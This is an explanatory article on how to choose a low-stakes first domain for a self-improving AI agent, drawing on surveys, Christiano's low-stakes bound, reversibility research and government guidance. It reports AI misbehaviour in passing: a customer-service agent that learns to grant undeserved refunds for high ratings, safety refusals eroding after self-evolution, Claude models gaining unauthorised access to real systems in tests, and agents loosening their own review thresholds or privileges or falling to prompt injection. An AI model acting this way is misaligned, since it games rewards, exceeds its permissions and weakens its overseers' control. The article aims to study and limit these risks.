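# Choosing a Low-Stakes First Domain for a Self-Improving AI Agent

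## What is a self-improving agent, and why does its first domain matter?

A self-improving agent is an AI system that acts through tools and makes lasting changes to itself based on its own results. Most current ones run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Given a situation, the model picks an action, such as searching a database or sending a message, and uses the result to decide what to do next. An ordinary agent works the same way from one job to the next unless an engineer changes it, but a self-improving agent may rewrite its instructions, store notes in memory, build new tools or retrain its model as it completes more jobs.

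Whoever deploys a self-improving agent has to choose its first domain. A domain is a kind of work together with the systems, data and people it touches, such as handling one company's support tickets. The usual advice is to start where failures do little harm and someone can check the results. That is sensible for any new software, but the choice is harder for an agent that changes with experience, because of what changes and how.

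### The parts that can change

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, splits an agent into a model and a scaffold. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. The scaffold is everything around the model that shapes what the agent does. In the survey's notation, the agent at time t is Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. The scaffold consists of prompts, memory, tools and control code, written Σₜ = (pₜ, mₜ, Tₜ, gₜ).

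For example, an agent that sorts support tickets reads each customer's message and files it in one of several queues, such as billing, technical faults or cancellations, where staff pick it up.

| Part | In the ticket sorter | A change the agent might make |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts (p) | Instructions that list the queues and what belongs in each | Add a rule for disputed charges |
| Memory (m) | Notes on earlier tickets, for use when a similar one arrives | Store a note that "frozen" usually refers to the app |
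| Tools (T) | A customer lookup and a function that files the ticket | Write a function that reads error codes from screenshots |
| Control code (g) | A rule that sends doubtful tickets to a person | Lower the number of tickets that count as doubtful |
| Model weights (θ) | The language model that reads the ticket | Retrain on last month's corrected tickets |

The survey sorts all self-improvement by whether it changes the agent's scaffold or its weights. Scaffold changes are quick, need few resources, and can usually be reversed by an operator. Weight changes take more time and resources. They can carry a skill over to other kinds of work, but a fault in the weights is hard to trace, while a bad prompt is easy to find and replace. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend keeping changes in the scaffold while feedback is noisy, and moving a new behaviour into the weights only after it has proved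 stable.

Not all adaptive behaviour counts as self-improvement. If the sorter looks up a customer's history, reclassifies a ticket and then retains nothing from the episode, it has adapted without improving itself. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) sets three conditions: the change must come from the agent's own experience, it must persist and alter later behaviour, and the system must be able to start some of its learning itself. The survey applies the last condition loosely because full autonomy was still an aspiration when it was written. In many systems described as self-evolving, people choose the data or approve the changes.

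### One turn of the cycle

Suppose the ticket sorter handles 1,000 tickets in a week. One turn of its improvement cycle could go like this.

1. The agent acts. It files all 1,000 tickets and keeps a record of what it read and did.
2. An evaluator scores the work. An evaluator is whatever does the scoring: a test, a program, another model or a person. Here it is a short program that compares the agent's queue with the queue where staff finally resolved the ticket. It finds 140 mismatches.
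3. The agent proposes a change. It reads the 140 failures and finds 60 of one type, in which customers complain of a charge after cancelling. The agent filed these under cancellations, and the billing team ended up solving them. It drafts a new line for its prompt: disputed charges go to billing, even when the customer mentions a cancellation.
4. The system tests the change. It runs the old and the new version on 300 held-out cases, tickets that the improvement process has never seen. The old version gets 258 right and the new one 267. The new version fixes 13 tickets and breaks four that used to go to the right place.
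5. An update gate accepts or rejects. The gate is the check that a changed version must pass before it replaces the current one. It might require a minimum gain, to guard against luck, and no new errors in the queue for hacked accounts. If the new version passes, it goes live, and the operator keeps a copy of the old one.

LinkedIn runs a similar system. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent whose prompts are revised about once a week. The system keeps a set of candidate prompts, scores each on labelled cases, has a language model combine and vary the best ones, and repeats the process. A prompt that breaks a company rule scores zero, however accurate it is. The best prompts are then checked for lost abilities and released in stages.

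In a two-week trial on live traffic, the share of conversations that reached the correct human queue rose from 38.2% to 68.8%, based on 356 labelled decisions for each version. The new version also looked up help articles differently, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from the improvement loop. The gain was smaller in an offline test of the prompt search alone, where the best prompt's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 73.3% after two generations, or two more correct answers on a set of 30 cases.

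### The update gate

Ren and colleagues write the gate as a rule for the scaffold:

Σₜ₊₁ = Σ̃ₜ₊₁ if V(Σ̃ₜ₊₁) = 1, and Σₜ₊₁ = Σₜ otherwise.

Σₜ is the current scaffold, Σ̃ₜ₊₁ is the candidate, and V is the verifier, such as a test suite, which returns 1 for a pass. The candidate replaces the current scaffold only if it passes. The formula doesn't specify what V checks, and most of the difficulty is in choosing that.

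The Gödel Machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected future reward. Today's agents rely on tests instead, and some compromise is unavoidable. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that when candidates can be any program, no gate that always reaches a decision can both reject every non-improvement and accept every improvement. The obstacle is candidates whose behaviour depends on the gate's verdict. Guarantees are possible when the test is bounded and the number of candidates is finite and known, because the gate can then check them all, but they cover only the score on that test. A narrow job such as ticket sorting fits these conditions fairly well, as long as the test cases resemble the tickets that come in.

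A strict acceptance test rejects most of the edits proposed for a self-improving agent. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes verifiers for other agents' tasks, went through 32 rounds of self-improvement, with one proposed edit in each. A mechanical check rejected edits that named a particular task or benchmark, since these might amount to memorising answers. Of the rest, only the four that brought Veritas closer to the official verdicts on a separate set of tasks were kept.

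Gates can also be wrong or lack the information needed to decide. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) describes a platform at the software company Uniphore whose gate can approve a change, reject it, or refer it to a person. It refers the change when nobody has measured how reliable the verifier is, or when no copy of the old version exists. Ren and colleagues warn that an agent that both proposes and approves changes ends up confirming its own judgments.

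### Changes before release and changes at work

The ticket example uses offline updating, in which the operator tests each change on a copy of the agent before releasing it. In runtime updating, a change takes effect while the agent is working, as when the sorter writes a note to its memory after one ticket and uses it for the next.

Gao and colleagues make a slightly different distinction, between learning during a task and learning between tasks. The two distinctions are easy to confuse. A memory note written between two tickets counts as learning between tasks, yet it can reach a customer within seconds, before anyone has tested it. The harm a mistake can do depends on whether changes must pass a check before they affect live work.

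Real systems vary in how tightly they control self-improvement. Live-SWE-agent, a programming agent in Ren and colleagues' survey, extends its own tools while fixing a software bug. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a more cautious approach in a support system for supercomputer users. Experts review the repairs, controlled experiments measure the effects, and the paper explicitly does not claim that the live system has modified itself. An agent can also test lessons before committing them to memory. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), the agent first applies a new lesson temporarily, then stores it permanently if it helps on the cases it was meant for, survives probes designed to refute it, and leaves previously solved cases intact.

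### How the choice differs from that for a fixed agent

Testing a self-improving agent before launch covers only its starting version, whereas a fixed agent will still be the version that was tested a month later. A sorting agent that a manager approved in January may have different instructions by March and a lower threshold for acting without human approval. Offline gates, which test each version before release, reduce this problem, but they catch only the kinds of damage their designers thought to test for.

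*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) shows how much an agent's behaviour can change outside the area being tested. A coding agent worked through a collection of real software bugs for three rounds and distilled its own strategies into memory. On a separate test, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the exercise and 54.4% afterwards, when it could use the new strategies. The model's weights had not changed, and the bugs had nothing to do with harmful requests. An owner who tested only bug-fixing would have seen nothing wrong. Newer models may be less affected than this one, which dates from 2025.

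An agent's average pass rate can also stay steady while its results on individual tasks change. Wang and Qi deployed three approved prompt edits, one at a time, in a simulated airline service desk with 50 tasks. Each edit changed the outcomes of 24% to 28% of the tasks, compared with 8% when the unchanged agent was rerun. Across the three edits, 18 outcomes went from fail to pass and 20 went from pass to fail, so the overall pass rate hardly changed. The first version's behaviour is therefore weak evidence for choosing a domain, and a better guide is what the agent's tools and permissions would allow a later, worse version to do.

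Mistakes also last longer in a self-improving agent. A fixed agent can repeat an error, but the flaw was already there when it was tested. A self-improving agent can pick up a new flaw from a single case and carry it into every similar case that follows. Shao and colleagues observed this in a simulated customer-service agent with a memory of past cases and customer ratings. It behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted a refund that the customer had no good claim to and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds bring high ratings, and by round 60 its score on their safety checks had collapsed.

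In a larger experiment, the same researchers gave seven models hand-written histories of this kind in sales, service, medicine and finance. Leading models of the time followed the misleading pattern in more than 60% of cases. Without the memory, none of the models ever did. Because the researchers wrote the histories to mislead, the figure measures how susceptible the models were and is weak evidence of how often such histories arise in ordinary work. Prompting the models to treat memories as references and decide independently lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

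Restoring a saved copy removes the lesson. In Wang and Qi's tests, this brought back the old behaviour as exactly as they could measure, but asking the system to write its own correction without access to the old prompt did not. Neither method can recover a refund that the agent has already paid.

A self-improving agent also needs errors to learn from. It has little to learn in a domain where it almost never fails, though such a domain would be ideal for a fixed agent. The ticket sorter found its billing rule because 60 tickets had gone wrong in the same way and staff had moved them to the right queue, which left a record. If staff had instead answered the misfiled tickets wherever they landed, the agent would have learned nothing and made the same errors again.

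Even visible failures need sorting, because many have causes outside the agent. An agent that trains on them unsorted may learn to compensate for a broken database. *CARE* (2026), a customer-service system that handles food-delivery complaints in several languages, uses a failure for training only after a review of the evidence has traced it to the model, and sends faults in other components for repair. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which retrains small models from their failures in use, likewise labels each group of failures as fixable through training or as external, for example because the input was ambiguous.

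A first domain has to produce failures that are frequent and clear enough to learn from, and those failures must do little harm. Ren and colleagues find that researchers have tended to develop these agents in controlled environments that give feedback and limit the harm from failure. Outside the laboratory, a domain often has only one of these properties. An agent that approves refunds may leave excellent records, but each mistake loses money and encourages customers to ask again. An agent that drafts slogans can fail repeatedly without doing harm, but nobody can tell within a week whether it has improved.

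Wang and Qi reach a similar pair of requirements from the engineering side. They let a change go live without human approval only if the operator can easily undo it and has measured the verifier's reliability. They argue that neither condition can make up for the other, because even a strong verifier's rare errors would be permanent if changes were irreversible, and an agent with a weak verifier would keep changing without getting better, even if each change were easy to undo. Their experiments cover one platform and only changes to prompts, and their rule concerns changes to the agent rather than damage in the world, such as money paid out. Choosing a domain requires considering both kinds of effect. The choice depends on how much harm a failure does, counting everything the agent does before someone notices and repairs it, and on whether the results are clear enough to steer the agent towards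 better work.

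## What makes a domain low-stakes?

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. Sorting support tickets is close to low-stakes, because one misfiled ticket wastes a few minutes and a company would hardly notice ten of them. Approving refunds is less so, because ten bad refunds show up in the accounts.

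### Christiano's formula

Suppose a system makes T decisions, one after another. Christiano's formal version uses two more quantities.

- ρ is the most that a single decision can cost, compared with the best alternative. It includes all later consequences of that decision, on the assumption that the system behaves perfectly from then on.
- k is the latency, meaning the number of decisions that go by before retraining on a given decision can take effect.

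An aligned system does what its operators want at every step. The low-stakes goal is to achieve total utility within O(ρk√T) of such a system's total utility, where O means "up to a constant factor".

Christiano splits the total shortfall into single steps. At each step, he compares the system's choice with the aligned choice, assuming perfect behaviour after either one. These differences add up to the total shortfall, so a training method can limit the total by keeping their sum small. The √T comes from online learning, the theory of systems that learn while they work. Ignoring the constant, the shortfall is at most 100ρk after 10,000 decisions and 1,000ρk after a million. That is at most ρk/100 per decision in the first case and ρk/1,000 in the second, so the average shortfall shrinks towards zero as the system keeps working.

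The product ρk is the damage the system can do before retraining corrects it. If ρk is small compared with the value of the work, the operator can let the system make mistakes and learn from them. If ρk is as large as everything the operator has to lose, the bound is useless, because the average becomes good only after a ruinous loss.

The argument rests on strong assumptions. The training signal has to measure the true value of each decision, and Christiano concedes that nobody can compute this when the effects take years to appear. The harm also has to be repairable, which rules out a system that could corrupt its own training or take control of resources before anyone corrects it. In addition, theory guarantees the √T rate for convex problems, where the error surface is shaped like a bowl. Neural networks don't have bowl-shaped error surfaces, so Christiano relies on heuristic grounds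 to expect a similar rate for them.

Christiano proposed the setting as a subproblem for research, not as advice to companies on where to deploy agents. When stakes are low, a system needn't handle every strange input correctly the first time, because retraining will fix its mistakes. Researchers can then concentrate on finding a good objective. An operator who uses ρk to choose where to deploy an agent does not get the guarantee. The ticket sorter's evaluator, which only compares queue names, is far from a perfect objective.

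In Christiano's argument, retraining fixes the harm, but a self-improving agent's update can also cause it, as when the customer-service agent described earlier learned to give undeserved refunds. The delay that matters to an operator is therefore the time between the harmful update and its repair.

### Two jobs compared

The figures in this comparison are invented.

| | Ticket labelling | Refund approval |
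|---|---|---|
| Largest loss from one mistake (ρ) | $2 | $300 |
| Decisions per day | 500 | 200 |
| Time until someone finds and corrects errors | 1 day | 30 days |
| Decisions before correction (k) | 500 | 6,000 |
| Exposure (ρk) | $1,000 | $1.8 million |

A refund mistake costs 150 times as much as a labelling mistake, but the exposure is 1,800 times as large because refund mistakes also take longer to catch. If the company checked its refunds every day, the exposure would fall to $60,000 with no change to the agent.

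Including error-detection time in k extends Christiano's definition, which covers only the time needed to retrain on data that already have a correct score. The extension matters because detection can take up nearly all of the delay. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). The earliest incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, until Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July. It stopped all tests of this kind the same day.

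The exposure is the most an agent can lose before someone steps in, and it loses that much only if it gets every decision wrong. Expected loss also depends on the error rate. Suppose the ticket sorter mislabels 14% of its tickets, as in the earlier example, and the refund agent errs only 1% of the time. The sorter makes 70 mistakes before the daily correction, at a cost of $140. The refund agent makes 60 mistakes in the 30 days before anyone corrects it, at a cost of $18,000. The refund agent loses about 130 times as much, even though it is more accurate.

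For a fixed agent, expected loss is usually a better guide than the maximum possible loss, because tests before launch can estimate the error rate. A self-improving agent's error rate can jump after a bad update, so its operator needs the expected loss to budget for ordinary weeks and the maximum possible loss to decide whether a bad update would be bearable.

### The criteria in official guidance

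Few operators can put a dollar figure on every mistake, and official guidance uses qualitative criteria instead. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood and lists factors for each. Also in May, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*.

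| Criterion | IMDA | Six agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | An impact factor; undoing is harder once an action creates obligations, such as a sale | One of three grounds for classifying an agent's actions, with impact and likelihood |
| Tolerance for error | An impact factor, together with the number and importance of the processes that rely on the agent | Human approval wherever an error would be costly |
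| Sensitive data | An impact factor, and a greater one if the agent has lasting memory | Non-sensitive tasks only |
| Access to outside systems | Raises both impact and likelihood | Every added component gives attackers another way in |
| People affected | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Speed of detection | No separate entry; advice on monitoring appears elsewhere | No separate entry; advice on monitoring appears elsewhere |

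IMDA's likelihood factors include the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and the complexity of the system around it. Feedback loops count as system complexity, so at least one factor counts against a self-improving agent in any domain, which is a reason to be stricter about impact.

The six agencies set a stricter limit than IMDA. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. Read literally, this rule would exclude three of IMDA's case studies, which cover payroll, recruitment and a private bank's checks on where clients' wealth came from, each with limits on what the agent may do. The stricter rule is easier to defend for a self-improving agent's first domain, because self-improvement may loosen such limits. The bank, for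 example, keeps its agents to narrow tasks inside a predefined workflow.

Neither document sets a threshold for low risk, so each organisation has to set its own. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA describes, did this for its internal IT tickets by scoring every ticket type on how bad a mistake would be, whether the action can be undone and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer. The user confirms the proposed action, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as repairs to failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and new releases of live software.

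Dayos scored types of ticket rather than whole departments, and the method would suit a self-improving agent too. "IT support" is too broad to call low-stakes or high-stakes until someone splits it into types of ticket. The scoring should be re-examined, though, because it depends on what "can be undone" means.

### What it takes to undo an action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. An action is "restorable" only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user already has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

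By this standard, Dayos's first tier looks less safe than its label suggests. Dayos counts password resets and access requests as fully reversible, but Waghmare and Sufi place changes to access and credentials in their second most serious class, "hard to recover". If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reverse the change in a minute, but the impostor still knows whatever they read in the meantime. Asking the user to confirm the reset doesn't help when the user is the impostor, and the audit may come two weeks later.

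Waghmare and Sufi also drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call through a common standard for connecting them to software. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 115 irreversible. The labels are rough. When one of them reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI assistant's help, he agreed with 75, raised 67 because he thought they understated the harm, and lowered six. People can evidently disagree even when they apply the same definitions to the same tool.

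Even an undo that works can erase later work. In the same paper's experiments, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed another paragraph, and the researchers then restored the saved copy. This removed both the agent's edit and the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. Merging the changes saved the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, the careful methods stopped and left the decision to a person.

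An action's reversibility depends on how long a mistake goes uncorrected. After an hour, few people or systems may have relied on it. After a month, colleagues may have built on the faulty file, customers may have replied to the mistaken message, and other systems may have copied the incorrect record. An operator who rates an action as reversible should also state how long it will remain reversible.

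Irreversible actions seem to be a small part of what agents do today. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls by customers' agents and found that only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, some of the actions may have been simulated, and nearly half the calls were for software work. An operator can infer little about a single domain from this average, because the share of irreversible actions there could be anywhere from zero to most of the work.

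A better estimate starts from the agent's tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's knowledge, which an operator can roll back by cutting off the recent part of its context, from its effects on the world, which can be rolled back only in part. It gives each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which is determined by the available tools and known before the agent starts. The ratio is useful for comparing candidate domains, but a self-improving agent that writes new tools changes its own ratio, and one with a permanent memory needs a saved copy of that memory before anyone can roll its knowledge back. The ratio also doesn't measure how much harm the irreversible actions could do.

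### Tolerance, data, outside systems and people

How much error a domain tolerates depends partly on how the agent's output is used. *Deploying AI*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a diagnostic program. The stakes can be low if the program reminds doctors of possibilities they may have forgotten, but they are high if doctors rely on it, even though its error rate is the same. The textbook also counts a program that proposes how proteins fold as low-stakes, provided that any resulting medicine goes through full testing. A reliable later check keeps the agent's errors from causing harm, but only while people keep doing it. IMDA warns that people come to over-trust an automated system that has worked well, so a domain can become riskier even if the agent doesn't change.

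Sensitive data raise the stakes because a leak is permanent. A self-improving agent can leak data in a way an ordinary agent can't, because it saves instructive cases for later use. A ticket sorter that stores a failed ticket may store the customer's card number with it, then draw on that note when it handles someone else's ticket. The operator can often keep sensitive data from the agent instead of avoiding the domain. In IMDA's payroll case, the company Terminal 3 keeps salaries, ID numbers and bank details inside protected hardware and gives the agent only reference codes, so the agent has nothing confidential to save.

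Connections to other systems can make a harmless job dangerous. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that triages support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company and gives it broad access without a proper review. An attacker takes over the component, uses the agent's stored permissions to reach account-management functions, and then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agent still only triages tickets, but the worst case is now as bad as it would be for an agent that handles refunds. In the invented comparison above, a shared permission would raise the exposure from $1,000 to $1.8 million.

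Attackers also make average harm a poor guide to a domain's stakes, because they choose the input that does the most harm, while ordinary tickets vary by chance. An attacker's text may end up in a self-improving agent's memory and influence later cases, so a public inbox is a worse first domain than an internal one with the same kind of tickets.

The number and position of the people affected deserve a separate entry, although neither document gives them one. A company that estimates the loss per mistake usually counts its own. When an agent used in recruitment rejects a good candidate, the company sees almost no loss, but the candidate loses a job and may never learn why. For this kind of reason, X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, has humans make the decisions at the shortlist and final selection stages.

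How soon a mistake is found also depends on whom it affects. An employee whose IT request is mishandled knows whom to call, but a customer may give up and leave, with no record of the error. Internal users who can recognise a bad result and easily report it shorten the delay before it is corrected. An operator can check that a domain has such users before the agent starts work.

### Rare errors at high volume

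A domain can be mistaken for low-stakes when its severe errors are too rare to show up in testing. *Deploying AI* gives the example of self-driving cars. Any one car is unlikely to encounter a particular strange object, but with millions of cars on the road, one of them will.

Even in a modest workflow, a rare severe error can become likely over many decisions. If each decision has an independent chance p of a severe error, the chance of at least one in n decisions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A ticket sorter that handles 500 tickets a day and makes a severe error on average once in 100,000 tickets would handle 182,500 tickets in a year, with an 84% chance of at least one severe error. A test on 300 held-out cases would have only a 0.3% chance of revealing the problem.

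Quick correction doesn't help much here, because one decision causes the whole loss. In Christiano's terms, the operator has misjudged ρ, which is the largest loss from a single decision. People tend to use the typical loss instead. Suppose one ticket in 500 reports a hacked account, and misfiling it costs $2,000 because the intruder stays in the account for another day. Then ρ is $2,000, and the formula's ceiling for the day is $1 million. The true worst case is about $3,000, since only one of the day's tickets can do that much damage. That is still three times the original $1,000, and one customer bears most of it.

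The objection is a good reason to look for the worst case in a domain before approving it, but most of the domain often remains usable. The company can send every ticket that mentions a hacked account straight to staff. The remaining tickets have a ρ near $2, except for the hacked-account tickets that the filter misses. If dangerous cases look just like harmless ones, no filter can separate them, and the whole domain should count as high-stakes.

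Assuming that errors are independent is also generous. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts the later count of Anthropic's test incidents at four, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The incidents had a common cause, an environment that someone had connected to the internet by mistake. Wherever that mistake was present, the risk was much higher than the average of four in 481 million. A bad update to a self-improving agent is also a common cause, so an error rate measured across earlier versions can be accurate and still be a poor guide to errors in the week after the update.

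### When some errors are permanent

Christiano's bound allows the total loss to grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of decisions. That makes sense if good decisions can make up for bad ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies what happens when they can't, and uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle.

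In one model of catastrophic risk, the payoff μₜ for decision t is the probability of getting through it without catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T, the chance of getting through all T decisions safely, whereas standard theory would add the payoffs. An agent that is 99.9% safe on each decision has an excellent average payoff but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe therefore has to shrink towards zero, not just the average chance per decision.

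An agent that learns by trial and error cannot achieve this, because any untried action might be excellent or ruinous, and the agent can only find out by taking it. The paper therefore adds a mentor, a person or system the agent can ask what to do. Its first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a share of decisions that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

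The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, and the agent can't use advice about one region to learn about the others. If there are many more regions than requests for help, the agent meets most regions without advice and has to guess. It guesses wrong a constant fraction of the time. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over a long enough run the product of the payoffs falls to zero.

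Learning safely from a mentor is easier when the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, and when an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. For these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that mostly follows an ordinary learning method, but asks for help when the current situation is very different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. As the number of decisions grows, the gap between its safety and the mentor's shrinks to zero, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks for help. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), proves that this kind of agent can also learn to earn nearly as much reward as the mentor in an environment that is never reset.

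These results concern the very long run. The 2024 bound on requests for help grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from constants and slower-growing factors, where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of features that describe a situation. For a million decisions, that is about 100,000 requests with one feature, or one decision in ten, and about 720,000 with ten features. Describing a real ticket or refund claim takes many more than ten features. The bound is an upper limit, so an agent might need less help in practice, but an operator has no theoretical reason to expect that a few questions will be enough.

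A domain where some errors are permanent may be acceptable as a first choice if a competent person is available to answer the agent's questions, new cases mostly resemble old ones, and the agent can recognise the exceptions. A self-improving agent must also be unable to change the rule for when it asks a person. The ticket sorter described earlier could treat fewer tickets as doubtful, which would save staff time and look like an improvement until an unfamiliar case arrived. Under the six agencies' guidance, too, designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval.

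In many organisations, it will be simpler to prevent permanent errors. For example, if the agent can draft a refund but only a clerk can send it, the agent can make as many mistakes as learning requires.

### Harm that builds up

A low-stakes judgment can also fail through steps that are each too small to matter. Christiano himself imagines a world in which safeguards force any large change to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. He writes that AI could still cause great trouble there if people do not understand what it is doing.

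The formula can handle steady deterioration as long as the objective measures it, because retraining then corrects it within k decisions. The problem is harm that the evaluator doesn't measure. Suppose the ticket sorter learns to favour queues that close tickets quickly, so customers with complicated problems get worse answers. If this costs an average of $1 a ticket and isn't included in any score, the company loses $182,500 in a year from a job with an official exposure of $1,000. The loss per decision is still small, but the correction delay has no limit because nobody is looking for the error.

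Small updates can also add up. IMDA suggests lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, but warns that small modifications can have large effects in a complex system. The evidence better supports the warning. In the simulated airline desk described earlier, approved prompt edits changed many individual results while the pass rate stayed steady. An operator who compares each edit only with the previous version could approve many edits without noticing how far the agent has drifted from the original. Comparing each new version with the original as well would reveal the drift.

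A domain's stakes can also rise while the agent's own work stays the same. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent whose permissions the organisation examines only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions, and an attacker who gets in through a minor tool then alters contracts and approves payments. The pattern is familiar from ordinary software, where a convenient script becomes essential before anyone has decided that it should. A similar worry applies to AI research, where individually harmless experiments can add up to a more capable system.

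Measurements of single actions miss all of this. Anthropic notes that its study of tool calls examined each call in isolation and could not reconstruct the longer sequences they belonged to. An operator sees more of the domain and can track totals and rates, such as money paid out per month or complaints per thousand customers, using figures that don't come from the agent's evaluator. A cap on the total limits losses even when nobody understands their cause. For example, a refund agent with a budget of $5,000 a month can lose no more than that in refunds, whatever it has learned.

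The six agencies ask for mechanisms that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier ones by itself, and they would forbid agents to change their own privileges. Both rules suit a self-improving agent, which could otherwise expand its own access if doing so raised its score. The rules don't cover changes that people make, such as connecting a new database or removing a check that never seems to catch anything. Such changes call for reassessing the domain, and some also create new legal duties for a system already in use.

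## Where have self-improving agents been put to work first, and with what results?

Most self-improving agents built on language models were first used to work on software. They usually run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what they can access and that operators can reset after a failure. A few have been used in ordinary business processes, such as LinkedIn's customer support.

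Before language models, self-improving programs usually started with games. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 adjusted its play in response to results, although Ren and colleagues note that its learning method stayed fixed. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO went further and rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but it relied on its user to judge the results and remove unproductive rules. By 2017, programs that trained by playing against themselves had surpassed people at chess and Go. They didn't need a user to judge the results, because the rules of a game determine who has won. Software tests now provide a similar check for agents that write code.

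### Six domains compared

Ren and colleagues compare six domains in which researchers have built self-improving agents. For each, they describe where the agent practises, what feedback it gets and what limits it.

| Domain | What the agent can safely break | What it learns from | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | A copy of a code repository | Tests that pass or fail, compiler errors, automated code analysis | Fixes must fit the rest of the code; awkward tools |
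| Web tasks | Pages in a simulated browser | Task completion, often known only at the end | Page layouts that vary and change |
| Games | Any match, because the game resets | Wins, losses and points | Long-range planning, hidden information, shifting opponents |
| Scientific research | Computer experiments, and some laboratory ones | Measurements, outputs of scientific software, critiques | Costly and noisy experiments, scattered knowledge |
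| Robotics | A simulated robot, with few real trials | Rewards and success signals | Safety, expensive data, differences between simulator and reality |
| Computer control | A virtual desktop | Task completion and checks of the computer's state | The variety of applications, especially unfamiliar ones |

The second column describes practice environments. Mistakes can have much worse consequences in live work, especially in computer control. If an agent deletes the wrong file on a virtual desktop, its operator can reset the desktop. On an employee's computer, the same agent could delete the only copy of a file, enter a password or make a payment. Success is also harder to check there, since it may depend on an outside account or on what the user wanted.

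Games give the clearest feedback, but a rising win rate can be misleading. Each new version of an agent can beat the one before it without any overall progress, as when version B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. The agent may also win by exploiting one opponent or a flaw in the game engine, and it loses that advantage when either changes. Games are useful for testing a method of self-improvement, but few companies have any use for an agent that plays them.

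On the web, feedback often comes late. If an agent fails to book a flight after 30 steps, the failure doesn't reveal which step went wrong. WebCoach, a browsing agent in the survey, keeps notes from earlier sessions so it can avoid repeating mistakes without retraining its model. These notes become outdated when a site changes its layout. Live websites also expose an agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text on a page and the agent follows it as an instruction.

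In scientific research, a failed simulation wastes computing time, while a failed laboratory experiment can waste materials or hurt someone. Even in simulations, a system can't easily determine by itself whether a finding is new or correct. It may therefore learn to produce results that look good to its evaluator but are worth little to scientists.

Robots have a similar problem with physical damage, so they do much of their learning in simulators, but the skills they learn there often transfer poorly to real machines. One system, MEDAL++, learns to undo each task as well as perform it, which lets a real robot practise repeatedly with little human help. This makes a domain more reversible, but only for tasks that can be undone, such as closing a drawer, and not for tasks like breaking an egg.

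### Why software usually comes first

A programming agent can change a copy of the code and test it before anyone relies on the change. If the change fails, the operator deletes it. In Christiano's terms, a single failure does little harm and can be corrected quickly. Software projects also have many past problems with known answers. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes real bug reports from projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and uses tests to check whether an agent's fix works.

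Software has another advantage over the other domains because the agent is itself a program, so the skills it needs for the job also help it change itself. The people who build agents are usually programmers, so they can judge the work without an expert from another field.

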